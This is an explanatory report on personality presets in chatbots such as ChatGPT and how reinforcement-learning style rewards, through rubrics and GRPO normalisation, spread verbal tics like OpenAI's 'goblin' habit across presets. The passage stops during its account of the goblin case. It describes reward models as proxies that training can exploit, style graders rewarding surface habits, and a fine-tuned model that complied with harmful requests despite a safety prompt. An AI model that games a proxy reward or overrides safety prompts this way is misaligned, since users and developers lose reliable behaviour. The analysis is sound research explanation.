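# Personality presets in chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, and how a reward for one preset changes the others

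## What personality presets are and how a chatbot is trained

A personality preset is a ready-made manner of speaking that a chatbot's user picks from a menu. If the preset works as intended, it changes the tone of the answers but leaves the information much the same. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had such a menu since 2025. OpenAI's help page for the feature shows how different presets answer the question of whether ants farm fungi. The Efficient answer is a yes and three plain sentences explaining that some ants gather plant material, grow fungus on it underground and eat what the fungus produces. The Cynical answer gives the same facts, adds that the ants are weirdly good at it, and ends with a jab at humans who cannot keep a houseplant alive for three weeks. The Quirky answer describes ants running mushroom ranches in the age of the dinosaurs and ends with a row of emoji.

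As of September 2026, the menu had seven options. The table gives OpenAI's description of each option and shows how its sample answer begins when the user asks for a simple maze game in Pygame, a toolkit for writing games.

| Preset | Style, as OpenAI describes it | What comes before the code |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | A note that the example is minimal and runs as it is, and how the grid and arrow keys work |
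| Professional | Polished, precise, formal | One sentence offering a complete, minimal example |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty, with light wit | Two sentences: one offering a small maze "you can actually run", one on what the game draws and how the arrow keys work |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging | "Nice, let's build one", then a short description |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative, with jokes and creative metaphors | "Nice, Pygame time" and a spiral emoji |
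| Efficient | Concise and plain | Nothing |
| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry, but practical when it matters | A joke that Pac-Man looks like an epic beside this maze |

The list has changed before. When OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a new version of the model in November 2025, the menu had eight presets, and OpenAI had just renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient. OpenAI withdrew the eighth preset, Nerdy, in March 2026, around the time it was tracing a spread of goblin metaphors through ChatGPT back to that preset. The list may change again, because OpenAI has begun to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone* quoted early users in November 2026 who complained that the merged version had lost its character.

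OpenAI says that a preset changes how ChatGPT communicates, but not what it can do or which safety rules it follows. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (2025), OpenAI executive Fidji Simo likewise wrote that the model has the same capabilities under every preset. Simo wrote that OpenAI offers presets because one default could not suit more than 800 million people, many of whom prefer a short menu to a large panel of settings. But Simo also reported that most users want one assistant that adapts its tone, rather than "split personalities".

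OpenAI also limits where the style should appear. If a user with Friendly selected asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, the code should not take on Friendly's conversational manner. The same goes for emails, résumés and social media posts, whose tone should follow the user's instructions and the context. OpenAI's help page gives no test results, so these limits are best read as statements of intent. They can still be used to judge a preset. For example, Cynical is working as intended if it puts a sarcastic remark above the maze code, but not if it puts one inside the code.

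### A preset is mostly a piece of text

A preset consists mainly of a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation with instructions for how the model should behave. Users usually don't see it. OpenAI published part of the prompt for the Nerdy preset in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It begins "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human", and its other instructions include undercutting pretension through playful language.

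Software developers who build on OpenAI's models can write such prompts themselves. OpenAI's guide for them, *Shaping your agent's personality*, compares this to ChatGPT's presets and offers four sample prompts. The sample for an efficient assistant rules out opinions, emotional language, emoji, greetings and closing remarks. Three of the four samples also include an instruction to keep the personality out of written work such as emails and code comments. This limit holds only as far as the model follows the instruction.

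The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training sets and which stay fixed while people use the chatbot. To produce an answer, a computer combines the weights with all the text it is given: the system prompt, the conversation so far and the latest question. Switching from Friendly to Cynical changes the text but not the weights. This fits OpenAI's statement in November 2025 that the personality settings apply across all its models and that a change takes effect at once, even in the middle of a chat. ChatGPT runs on more than one model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since October 2026 the Chat tab has used GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro and business plans and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans. The presets are not split between these models, and within any one model they all share the same weights.

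A preset is mostly a piece of text, but a developer can also train the model to respond to that text in a particular way, as OpenAI did with Nerdy. The finished Nerdy preset was a prompt plus the changes training had made to the model's weights to make that prompt work better. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines a persona as a pattern of behaviour in the model, which many different system prompts may elicit. A preset uses just one of those prompts.

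Several other features of ChatGPT alter its tone, and a tester who wants to know what a preset does has to hold them apart.

Custom instructions are text the user writes, up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. They apply to all chats. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* directs developers who want a similar effect to system messages. In practice, presets differ because OpenAI writes them, so it knows their wording in advance and can train the model with exactly those words, which it cannot do for millions of private instructions.

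OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes memory as information that ChatGPT gathers over time from past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps. OpenAI may add the relevant parts to a new conversation. Memory can work against a preset. For example, a saved preference for serious, professional replies may mute or override the visible traits of Quirky. Since December 2025, ChatGPT has also had separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which can be set to more, less or default, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025).

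Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term "character training" for changing a model's weights to give it a stable base personality. Anthropic added such a step to its chatbot Claude with the Claude 3 models. Lambert reports that a personality trained this way is more robust than one requested in a prompt. Presets share one set of weights, but a developer could in principle train a separate model for each personality. A habit learned by the cynical model could then reach the friendly one only if someone reused the cynical model's answers as training data.

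### How a chatbot learns to answer

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 1*, the resulting model assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it produces a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Because people of all kinds wrote the pretraining text, the model can produce a wide range of voices, but it has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant.

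Later stages adjust those probabilities, and for this purpose it is convenient to look at the model as a policy: a probability distribution over answers, given a condition and a question. The condition is the system prompt in force. In symbols the policy is

π_θ(*y* | *c*, *x*),

the probability of answer *y* under condition *c* to question *x*, where θ stands for the weights. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it. The condition *c* changes from preset to preset. There is only one θ.

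Lambert puts the later stages in the order that most accounts follow, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers by raising the probability of each token in them. Either people or an earlier model may write these answers. If an earlier model writes them, the new model learns to imitate its verbal habits as well as the content.

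Imitation needs someone to produce the right answer, and for matters of tone it is much easier to recognise a better answer than to write the ideal one. So developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. From many such comparisons they train a reward model, a second model whose output is a single number for how good an answer is. The usual recipe fits the numbers so that the gap between two scores predicts the human choice:

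P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. If *A* leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. A reward model of this kind is only what Lambert calls a proxy for human judgement. It also gives each answer a single score. If an explanation is clear, funny and mentions a gremlin, the score doesn't show how much each of these features contributed to it.

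The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, called rollouts, to a set of questions. The reward model scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model then generates new rollouts and the process repeats. Developers can add other scores to the reward model's, including one for sounding like a particular preset. The method is attractive because nobody has to write the high-scoring answers. It can also produce odd results for the same reason, since a phrase that appears in a few rollouts by chance will become more common if those rollouts tend to score well.

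Because the reward is a proxy, a model that pursues it without limit can end up with answers that score highly and read badly. The standard brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood before reinforcement learning, and treats it as the reference model. Training then aims for the largest value of

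average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become than it was under the reference. An answer that is now ten times as likely contributes about 2.3, and one whose probability has not moved contributes nothing. The number β sets the price of moving away. In the ordinary set-up the developer computes the penalty on the same rollouts that receive the rewards, so it restrains the model directly only under the system prompts that appear in that training run.

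### The default persona and leakage

A model's default persona is the way it behaves without a preset or any other behavioural instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the helpful assistant that a trained model adopts without being told how to act. The Default option in ChatGPT's menu is probably not quite the same thing, because it seems to have its own system prompt. In January 2026 OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and its *Model Release Notes* list the change as a "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". Researchers who work with open models, whose weights anyone can download, can leave the system prompt out.

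In a small experiment by Zhao and colleagues, system prompts only partly overrode tendencies in a model's weights. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt. Its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they then added a safety prompt that explicitly told the model to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. Prompting the original model to accept harmful requests raised its rate to 76.1%, less than the 100% reached by fine-tuning. The experiment covers one small model and a behaviour far from matters of style, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system prompt simply replaces one character with another.

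In that experiment, the model was trained with no system prompt, and the effect persisted when one was used. With presets, the main concern is that training under one preset's prompt will change answers given under another preset or under none. In this report, "leakage" means that a behaviour rewarded only under one condition becomes more frequent under another. For example, OpenAI might reward metaphors under Quirky and find that they become more frequent under Efficient, which some users choose to avoid such language.

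Leakage requires a rise in the behavior. Friendly and Quirky both call for some wit, so a joke under Friendly is evidence of leakage only if jokes there have become more common since the training under Quirky. Sarcasm in code requested under Cynical is a different problem, because the preset's style is appearing where it doesn't belong under its own prompt. A developer might fix that by rewording the prompt or scoring such answers lower. Leakage is harder to notice because the people who train and test a preset mostly look at answers given under that preset.

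A developer can reward only the answers a chatbot gives under one prompt, but the resulting update changes weights that the chatbot uses under every prompt.

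## Training a preset with rewards, step by step

OpenAI has not published its full method for training presets. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI describes a reward that was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality and was applied only to answers produced under that preset's prompt. It does not explain how the grader worked, which questions the model had to answer, or how much weight the style reward had relative to everything else.

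Microsoft AI has published more detail about its training. Its June 2026 technical report *MAI-Thinking-1*, on a reasoning model with about a trillion weights, describes how the company trained the model's manner of answering, including the grading scale. The company trained only one default style. To adapt the procedure to presets, a developer would write a system prompt for each preset, have the model answer under that prompt, and grade the answers against that preset's description.

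### Writing the style down and choosing questions

The developer has to describe the style twice, once in the system prompt and once in a rubric for the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of criteria that describes better and worse performance. In the prompt, the developer can simply ask for playfulness, but the rubric has to specify how much is enough and how much is too much, which is easy to get wrong. For example, one of OpenAI's sample prompts for developers, written for an "exploratory" assistant, calls for brief analogies where they help and rules out humour for its own sake. An AI judge can easily tell whether an answer contains an analogy, but it is harder to tell whether the analogy helps, and a judge that gets this wrong will reward analogies that are only decorative.

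Microsoft AI's style guide is fairly concrete. Emoji belong only in clearly casual contexts, and never at the start of a list or as a sign-off. The tone is professional unless the user directly asks for something playful. Answers should put the important information first, with little preamble. A guide for the Quirky preset would reverse several of these rules but would need the same level of detail.

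The next step is to collect questions. For style training, Microsoft AI used conversations from its consumer Copilot chatbot (with personal information filtered out), from contractors who wrote them, and from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots without knowing which is which. It sorted the conversations by what the user wanted, such as creative writing, practical guidance or chit-chat, and collected more where the model was weak. It left out coding, mathematics, science and complicated instructions.

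That omission makes sense for a default style, but it would leave a gap in a preset's training. If the model never sees a coding question under the Quirky prompt, no grader marks it down for putting a joke in the code. The alternative is to include coding questions and have the rubric reward restraint, giving full marks to a plain shipping-cost function and a low grade to one whose variables are named after wizards. A playful preset also needs training questions on distressing subjects, because playfulness does the most damage there. In its safety training, Microsoft AI has a judge check the tone of answers about self-harm, which should acknowledge the difficulty without moralising.

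### Generating and scoring the rollouts

The model now answers each question many times under the preset's prompt. These answers, called rollouts, differ because the choice of each token is partly random, and the model learns from comparing them. Microsoft AI first sampled 16 rollouts per question and kept the question only if between 5% and 80% of them passed. It then generated the full group, typically 128 rollouts, and applied a similar filter with a lower limit of 10%. Comparing rollouts teaches the model little if nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail.

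To score the rollouts in its training for helpfulness, safety and style, the company combined a reward model with AI judges and ordinary programs.

The reward model learned from people's ratings of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. It takes in several answers together, whereas a standard reward model scores one at a time, and this makes the scores easier to compare. However, the order of the answers affects their scores, and the scores for later answers are noisier. Microsoft AI therefore runs the reward model once for each answer, rotating the list so that each answer comes first once, and keeps only the first answer's score from each run. The final score is the probability that the reward model assigns to a rating of 5.

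An AI judge is a language model with a rubric in its prompt. A developer can quickly change what the judge rewards by rewriting the rubric, without collecting new ratings or retraining a reward model. For style, each judge gives 0 for a major problem, 1 for a minor one and 2 for none. Microsoft AI found, though it gives no figures, that these coarse grades worked better than finer scales or rubrics written for each question, because they let the judge interpret the rubric to suit the answer and so made the grader harder to game. Because the scale marks faults, an answer with no faults can't earn extra for being delightful. A grader for Quirky would probably have to reward the presence of something, such as jokes or imaginative metaphors, which the model could then overproduce.

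Programs check whatever a computer can verify exactly, such as whether an answer meets a request to use fewer than ten words. They also correct for biases in the AI judges. Microsoft AI observed that rubric-based AI feedback tends to favour longer answers with more stylistic features, so it set an acceptable range of lengths for each context in advance and penalised answers outside it. But nobody can write an equivalent check for a verbal habit before knowing which habit to look for.

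### Combining the scores

Each rollout now has several scores, and the training algorithm needs one. The obvious method is a weighted sum. In the notation of Shan and Shao, the reward for answer *y* to question *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ₖ × *s*(*c*ₖ, *x*, *y*),

where *s* is the score on criterion *c*ₖ and *w*ₖ is that criterion's weight. The trouble is that a high score on one criterion can buy off a low score on another. Suppose safety and general quality each have a weight of 0.4 and style has 0.2, with every score between 0 and 1. A charming, well-written answer that gives dangerous instructions scores 0 for safety and 1 for the rest, for a total of 0.60. A stiff refusal scores 1 for safety, 0.3 for quality and 0.2 for style, for a total of 0.56. Training on these numbers would favour the dangerous answer.

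This is a realistic worry. When Microsoft AI audited a set of rollouts, it found that its reward model had given a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that broke the safety policy. The company uses a gate to fix this, which gives the lowest possible reward to any answer that fails the safety check, whatever its other scores. The dangerous answer in the example would get 0, however charming it was.

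Microsoft AI also uses a lexicographic rule for instruction following. It ranks answers the way a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The checks on the user's instructions are the primary signal. Suppose the user asked for a single paragraph. If some rollouts obey and others don't, only obedience counts in that group, so wit can't make up for ignoring the instruction. If they all do equally well, the next score, such as general quality, decides between them. The rule also avoids the problem of mismatched scales, because it only compares scores from the same grader. In a plain sum, a grader that marks out of 100 would outweigh one that marks out of 1.

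Microsoft AI applies its style graders only after an answer has met the safety constraints and passed the programmatic checks, and then weights them alongside the other graders. This keeps style rewards from overriding safety or following instructions, but it doesn't prevent verbal tics, because an answer can call a bug in someone's code a gremlin and still be safe, correct and one paragraph long.

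### Reward shaping in the strict and the loose sense

Microsoft AI calls its lexicographic rule "reward shaping", and developers often use the phrase for any adjustment to a reward that steers training. A style bonus is reward shaping in this loose sense, but not in the stricter sense, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

The strict meaning grew out of a practical problem. When success is rare, a designer may want to reward a learning system for progress, but such rewards can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. The designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point per round trip forever without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes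 researchers who had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which payments are safe. The designer assigns every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Moving to a better state earns a payment, and moving back returns it. Adding *F* never changes which policy is best. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or shifting them by a constant, Ng and colleagues proved that this is the only kind of change that is safe in general. Any other may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

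For a chatbot, the state is the prompt, the question and the answer so far, and each new token moves the model to the next state. Without discounting, the payments over an answer of *T* tokens add up to

[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*_T₋₁)] = Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the answer. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each bonus is normally subtracted at the next step, so one given at the last step would remain. The potentials in the middle cancel, so with Φ(*s*_T) = 0 the total is −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the prompt and the question. All answers to that question get the same total, so their ranking doesn't change. A developer could add 0.20 when a metaphor appears, but would have to subtract it before the answer ended.

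A style bonus, by contrast, gives some finished answers more reward than others, and nothing later subtracts it. Suppose a plain answer scores 0.70 for quality and a playful but vaguer one scores 0.62. A bonus of 0.20 for playfulness raises the playful answer to 0.82, putting it ahead of the plain one. The bonus comes only once per answer, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour earns the most reward, even though it avoids the runaway accumulation of the bicycle example.

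A developer training a preset wants the bonus to change which answer is best, because otherwise the preset would have no effect. But no theorem guarantees that the rest of the answer will stay the same. Anything the bonus rewards, intended or not, becomes part of what the model is trained to produce.

### How a tic gets rewarded

To turn rewards into changes in the weights, Microsoft AI uses a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in their work on DeepSeekMath. GRPO compares each rollout with the others for the same question. The advantage of rollout *i* is

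*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where *R*ᵢ is its combined reward. A rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and one with a negative advantage less so.

Suppose a user with Quirky selected asks why bread dough rises, and the model produces eight rollouts. All eight correctly explain that yeast gives off gas. Six score 0.60. The other two add that the yeast cells are tiny gremlins burping in the dough, and they score 0.80 because the grader rewards playful metaphors. The mean is (6 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.80) / 8 = 0.65. Six scores are 0.05 below the mean and two are 0.15 above it, so the average squared distance is 0.0075 and the standard deviation is √0.0075 = 0.087. The plain rollouts get an advantage of −0.05 / 0.087 = −0.58, and the gremlin rollouts get +0.15 / 0.087 = +1.73.

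The algorithm applies a rollout's advantage to every one of its tokens. It doesn't single out the gremlins as the source of the extra 0.20, so "yeast" and "gas" in those two answers get the same +1.73. But "yeast" also appears in the six plain answers, where it gets −0.58 each time. Its pushes add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. "Gremlins" appears only in the two high-scoring answers, so its pushes add up to +3.46. These sums are a simplification, because the effect of a push also depends on the words around the token. Any other word that happens to appear only in those two answers gets the same boost. Over many questions such coincidences should average out, while a word that the grader consistently favours keeps gaining.

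The algorithm limits how far one round of training can go. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model generated the rollout, and stops rewarding increases beyond a certain ratio. With the settings Microsoft AI reports, this ratio is between 2.5 and 5 for a token in a favoured rollout, depending on how varied the model's output is at the time. The next round starts from the new probabilities, so increases can compound. In an extreme case, eight rounds of 2.5-fold growth would take a word from one chance in ten thousand to about one in seven.

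#### Why a tiny preference can count as much as a large one

Now suppose gremlins raise the score only slightly, so those two answers get 0.62 instead of 0.80. The mean is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.0087. The advantages are −0.005 / 0.0087 = −0.58 and +0.015 / 0.0087 = +1.73, the same as before. The push on the weights is therefore unchanged, even though the gap between the scores is a tenth as large.

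This holds for any gap. If a share *p* of the rollouts scores higher than the rest by an amount *d*, the standard deviation is *d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing by it cancels *d* and leaves

+√((1 − *p*)/*p*) for the higher-scoring rollouts and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for the others.

Only the share matters. For a group of eight, the formulas give these values:

| Rollouts with the metaphor | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
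|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training reinforces each answer containing the metaphor most strongly when the metaphor is rare. Once it is common, training mainly penalizes the few answers that lack it. This stops only when all eight answers have the metaphor, because there is then no difference to reward.

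These numbers vary slightly with the software. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula used here, which averages the squared distances over all eight rollouts. Dividing by seven instead, as some statistical software does, gives −0.54 and +1.62. Developers also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes. A constant of 0.0001 lowers the advantage for the 0.02 gap only from 1.73 to 1.71, so it does little to limit the effect of such a small gap.

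*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores gives some questions more weight than others, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the questions that gain weight are those on which almost all the rollouts agree. Both papers are mainly about tasks with right and wrong answers. The damage is limited there because, when every score is 0 or 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is always between 0.33 and 0.50. With fractional scores, it can be much smaller. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from training a model to recommend items, with scores based on how many of 40 people had named an item. When one list in a group contained an item that only one person had named, it could get the same advantage as a list with an item that all 40 had named.

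Style scores can fall on either side of this line. Grades of 0, 1 or 2 can't differ by 0.02, so Microsoft AI's coarse scale offers some protection, whether or not the company chose it for that reason. But the same rollouts also get a score from the reward model, which is a probability and can differ by any amount. The company's filter on pass rates may not help, because it counts passes and ignores how far apart the scores are. If the pass mark were 0.61, two of the eight bread answers would pass, and that 25% rate is well inside the permitted range.

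If the scores are combined lexicographically, a lower-ranked score has no influence when the rollouts differ on a higher-ranked one. When the rollouts tie on every higher-ranked score, only differences in the lower-ranked score remain, and the division scales them up to full size. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are easy enough that every rollout is safe, correct and obedient, and on these a slight stylistic preference could determine the whole update.

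One repair is to leave out the division, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes. The gremlin answers then get +0.15 when the gap is 0.20 and +0.015 when it is 0.02. Another is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of questions, which also keeps small gaps small. Both repairs have drawbacks. In the recommendation experiments of *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, one run with group-by-group division and fractional scores broke down after about 850 steps, but another trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. On a model with two billion weights, the division improved results. The paper treats the extreme amplification as a worst case.

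*GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the total better distinguishes an answer that is both correct and short from one that is only correct. This could make matters worse for a style reward. If the raw rewards are added first, a 0.02 gap in style is negligible next to a full point for correctness. Normalising them separately brings the style gap to the same scale as the correctness gap, even when the rollouts differ in correctness, unless the developer gives style a small weight.

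### Recipes that do not reward rollouts

A developer can train a character without this kind of reinforcement learning. Lambert writes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that researchers had published very little about character training by mid-2026, although leading companies rely on it. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic describing how the company trains Claude's character. People write down the traits they want, and the model then makes up questions relevant to each trait, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait.

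Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open recipe for character training in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 characters, including sarcastic, humorous, poetic and deliberately malicious ones, on three open models with four to eight billion weights. For each character they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. One of the humorous character's statements is about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity even to serious subjects.

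The training had two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training answered the same questions without the constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), always treating the larger model's answer as preferred and the other as rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these texts.

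Maiya and colleagues tested how deep the characters went by having the original model answer a question in its usual voice and then asking the trained model to continue. They used a classifier to identify the intended character from the continuation. It scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.79 after the first stage alone. In 89% of comparisons, an AI judge also found the trained Llama's answers more coherent than those of the same model with only a system prompt. For Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 57%, close to an even split. The judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, which had supplied the preferred answers, and the researchers warn of possible bias and circularity.

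They also wanted the character to become the model's default and to persist when the model is told to drop it, whereas a preset should disappear as soon as the user picks another one. The recipe avoids this problem by producing a separate set of small add-on weights for every combination of model and character, so the sarcastic and poetic characters never share an update.

In a post with the same main title, *Open Character Training*, the blogger mo repeated the original method and also tried putting a reward back in. The blogger trained a reward model to tell the larger model's in-character answers from the smaller model's ordinary ones, then used it to train a flattering character with reinforcement learning. The model picked up surface habits, including a stock opening that began "A bold", and the variety of its output, measured as entropy, fell by 43%. A stronger KL penalty combined with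 a different starting point removed the habits, but then the model didn't learn to flatter. The blogger concluded that the reward model had learned to recognise a style and not a character. This is one person's experiment with one character on a small model, but as in the bread example, the reward model favoured whatever set the two groups of answers apart, including a catchphrase.

The simplest alternative is to define the preset in the system prompt, without training. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the preset can't affect others through training, and a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon. OpenAI advises developers who build presets this way to start with a minimal personality, test it and keep task rules out of it. The drawback is that models abandon a prompted personality more easily than a trained one. When Maiya and colleagues told models to stop role-playing, those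 with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant.

Other training may weaken that hold further. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, makes models respond less to persona prompts. This can keep an unsuitable persona from causing arithmetic mistakes, but it is a drawback when the user wants the persona. Mixing varied persona prompts into the training raised scores on PersonaGym, a test of staying in character, by 11.4% over ordinary training of this kind. A company that relies only on prompts for its presets may therefore find that the presets weaken as it trains its models to reason better, which is a reason to include the presets' prompts in training.

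## The case of ChatGPT's Nerdy preset and its goblins

On April 29, 2026, OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures so often in its metaphors. Its staff had started with a vague complaint about tone and traced the habit to one particular reward. Most of their steps would work for any habit that appears under several presets.

### From a complaint to a reward

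After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for specific verbal tics that might explain this. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%.

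In other words, "goblin" was 2.75 times as frequent as before and "gremlin" about 1.5 times. Neither figure shows how common the words were. If 4 in 100,000 answers had mentioned goblins before the launch, 11 would have afterwards, and most users would never have seen one. A count over all answers also includes answers to people who asked about goblins. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming and did not pursue the matter for some months.

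The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 complained of seeing the word "goblin" in almost every conversation, including three times in four messages. One of the model's answers contained the warning "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected other examples from users, including an explanation that "ovens are filthy little goblins".

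This time OpenAI broke the count down by preset. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The other 33.3% of mentions were spread across the remaining 97.5% of responses, so Nerdy had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Even so, a third of all mentions reached people who were not using Nerdy.

That third is not necessarily all leakage, since some of those goblins may have been there all along. The evidence of a rise comes from an OpenAI chart comparing GPT-5.2, from December 2025, with GPT-5.4. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reprinted the chart.

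| Preset | Change in goblin mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 level as a multiple of GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881.4% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737.3% | 8.4 |
| Cynical | +452.9% | 5.5 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | Slight fall | Just under 1 |

The rise was largest under the playful and sarcastic presets, and there was none under Efficient and Professional, which call for plain or formal language. The habit rewarded under Nerdy may have spread mainly to prompts that resemble Nerdy's. It may also have spread to every preset and been suppressed by the Efficient and Professional prompts.

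The chart also suggests why nobody caught the problem earlier. The following estimate assumes that the 66.7% describes GPT-5.4, that Nerdy's share of responses had not changed since December, and that mentions outside Nerdy grew as they did under Default. For every 100 mentions in GPT-5.4's responses, the same number of GPT-5.2 responses would have contained 66.7 / 39.8 = 1.7 under Nerdy and 33.3 / 1.64 = 20.3 elsewhere. Nerdy would then have accounted for about 8% of the mentions, at about three times the rate per response of the rest. A breakdown by preset in December would have shown a playful preset using somewhat more playful language, which would have given little reason to investigate.

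#### The audit of the rewards

OpenAI suspected that its training for following personality instructions was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to go through answers that models had generated during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers containing either word.

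The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, and it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. It would be the same whether goblins raised the score by 0.01 in those datasets or by 0.30. The size of the difference may matter little, because if OpenAI's algorithm divides by the spread of scores within each group, as GRPO does, a tiny but consistent preference can push the model as hard as a large one. A more serious problem is that OpenAI does not give the number of datasets. It could be as few as 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the reward had no bias and each dataset were a coin toss, at least 16 of 21 would favour creature words about 1.3% of the time. But Codex was looking for whichever reward stood out, and among 20 unbiased rewards there would be nearly a one in four chance of finding at least one such result. Luck is still a poor explanation,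 because the reward that stood out belonged to the preset that the breakdown had already implicated.

It is less certain that the grader was rewarding the creatures themselves. Answers that mentioned a goblin were probably more playful in other ways too, and the grader may have rewarded that overall playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again would test this directly. Training makes the word more likely in either case, as with the gremlins in the bread dough, but anyone repairing the grader needs to know whether it rewarded the creatures or the playfulness.

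#### With and without the Nerdy prompt

The audit explained why goblins appeared under the Nerdy preset but not why they appeared elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the creatures appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose in both sets at the same time and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the behavior had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to responses outside the preset.

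The same relative increase can mean very different absolute increases. If goblin mentions rose from 1% to 8% of answers with the Nerdy prompt and from 0.02% to 0.16% without it, both rates would have grown eightfold, but the first would have risen by 7 percentage points and the second by 0.14. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI described its finding only in words. A habit can therefore grow by the same proportion under another preset and still be too rare there for most readers to notice.

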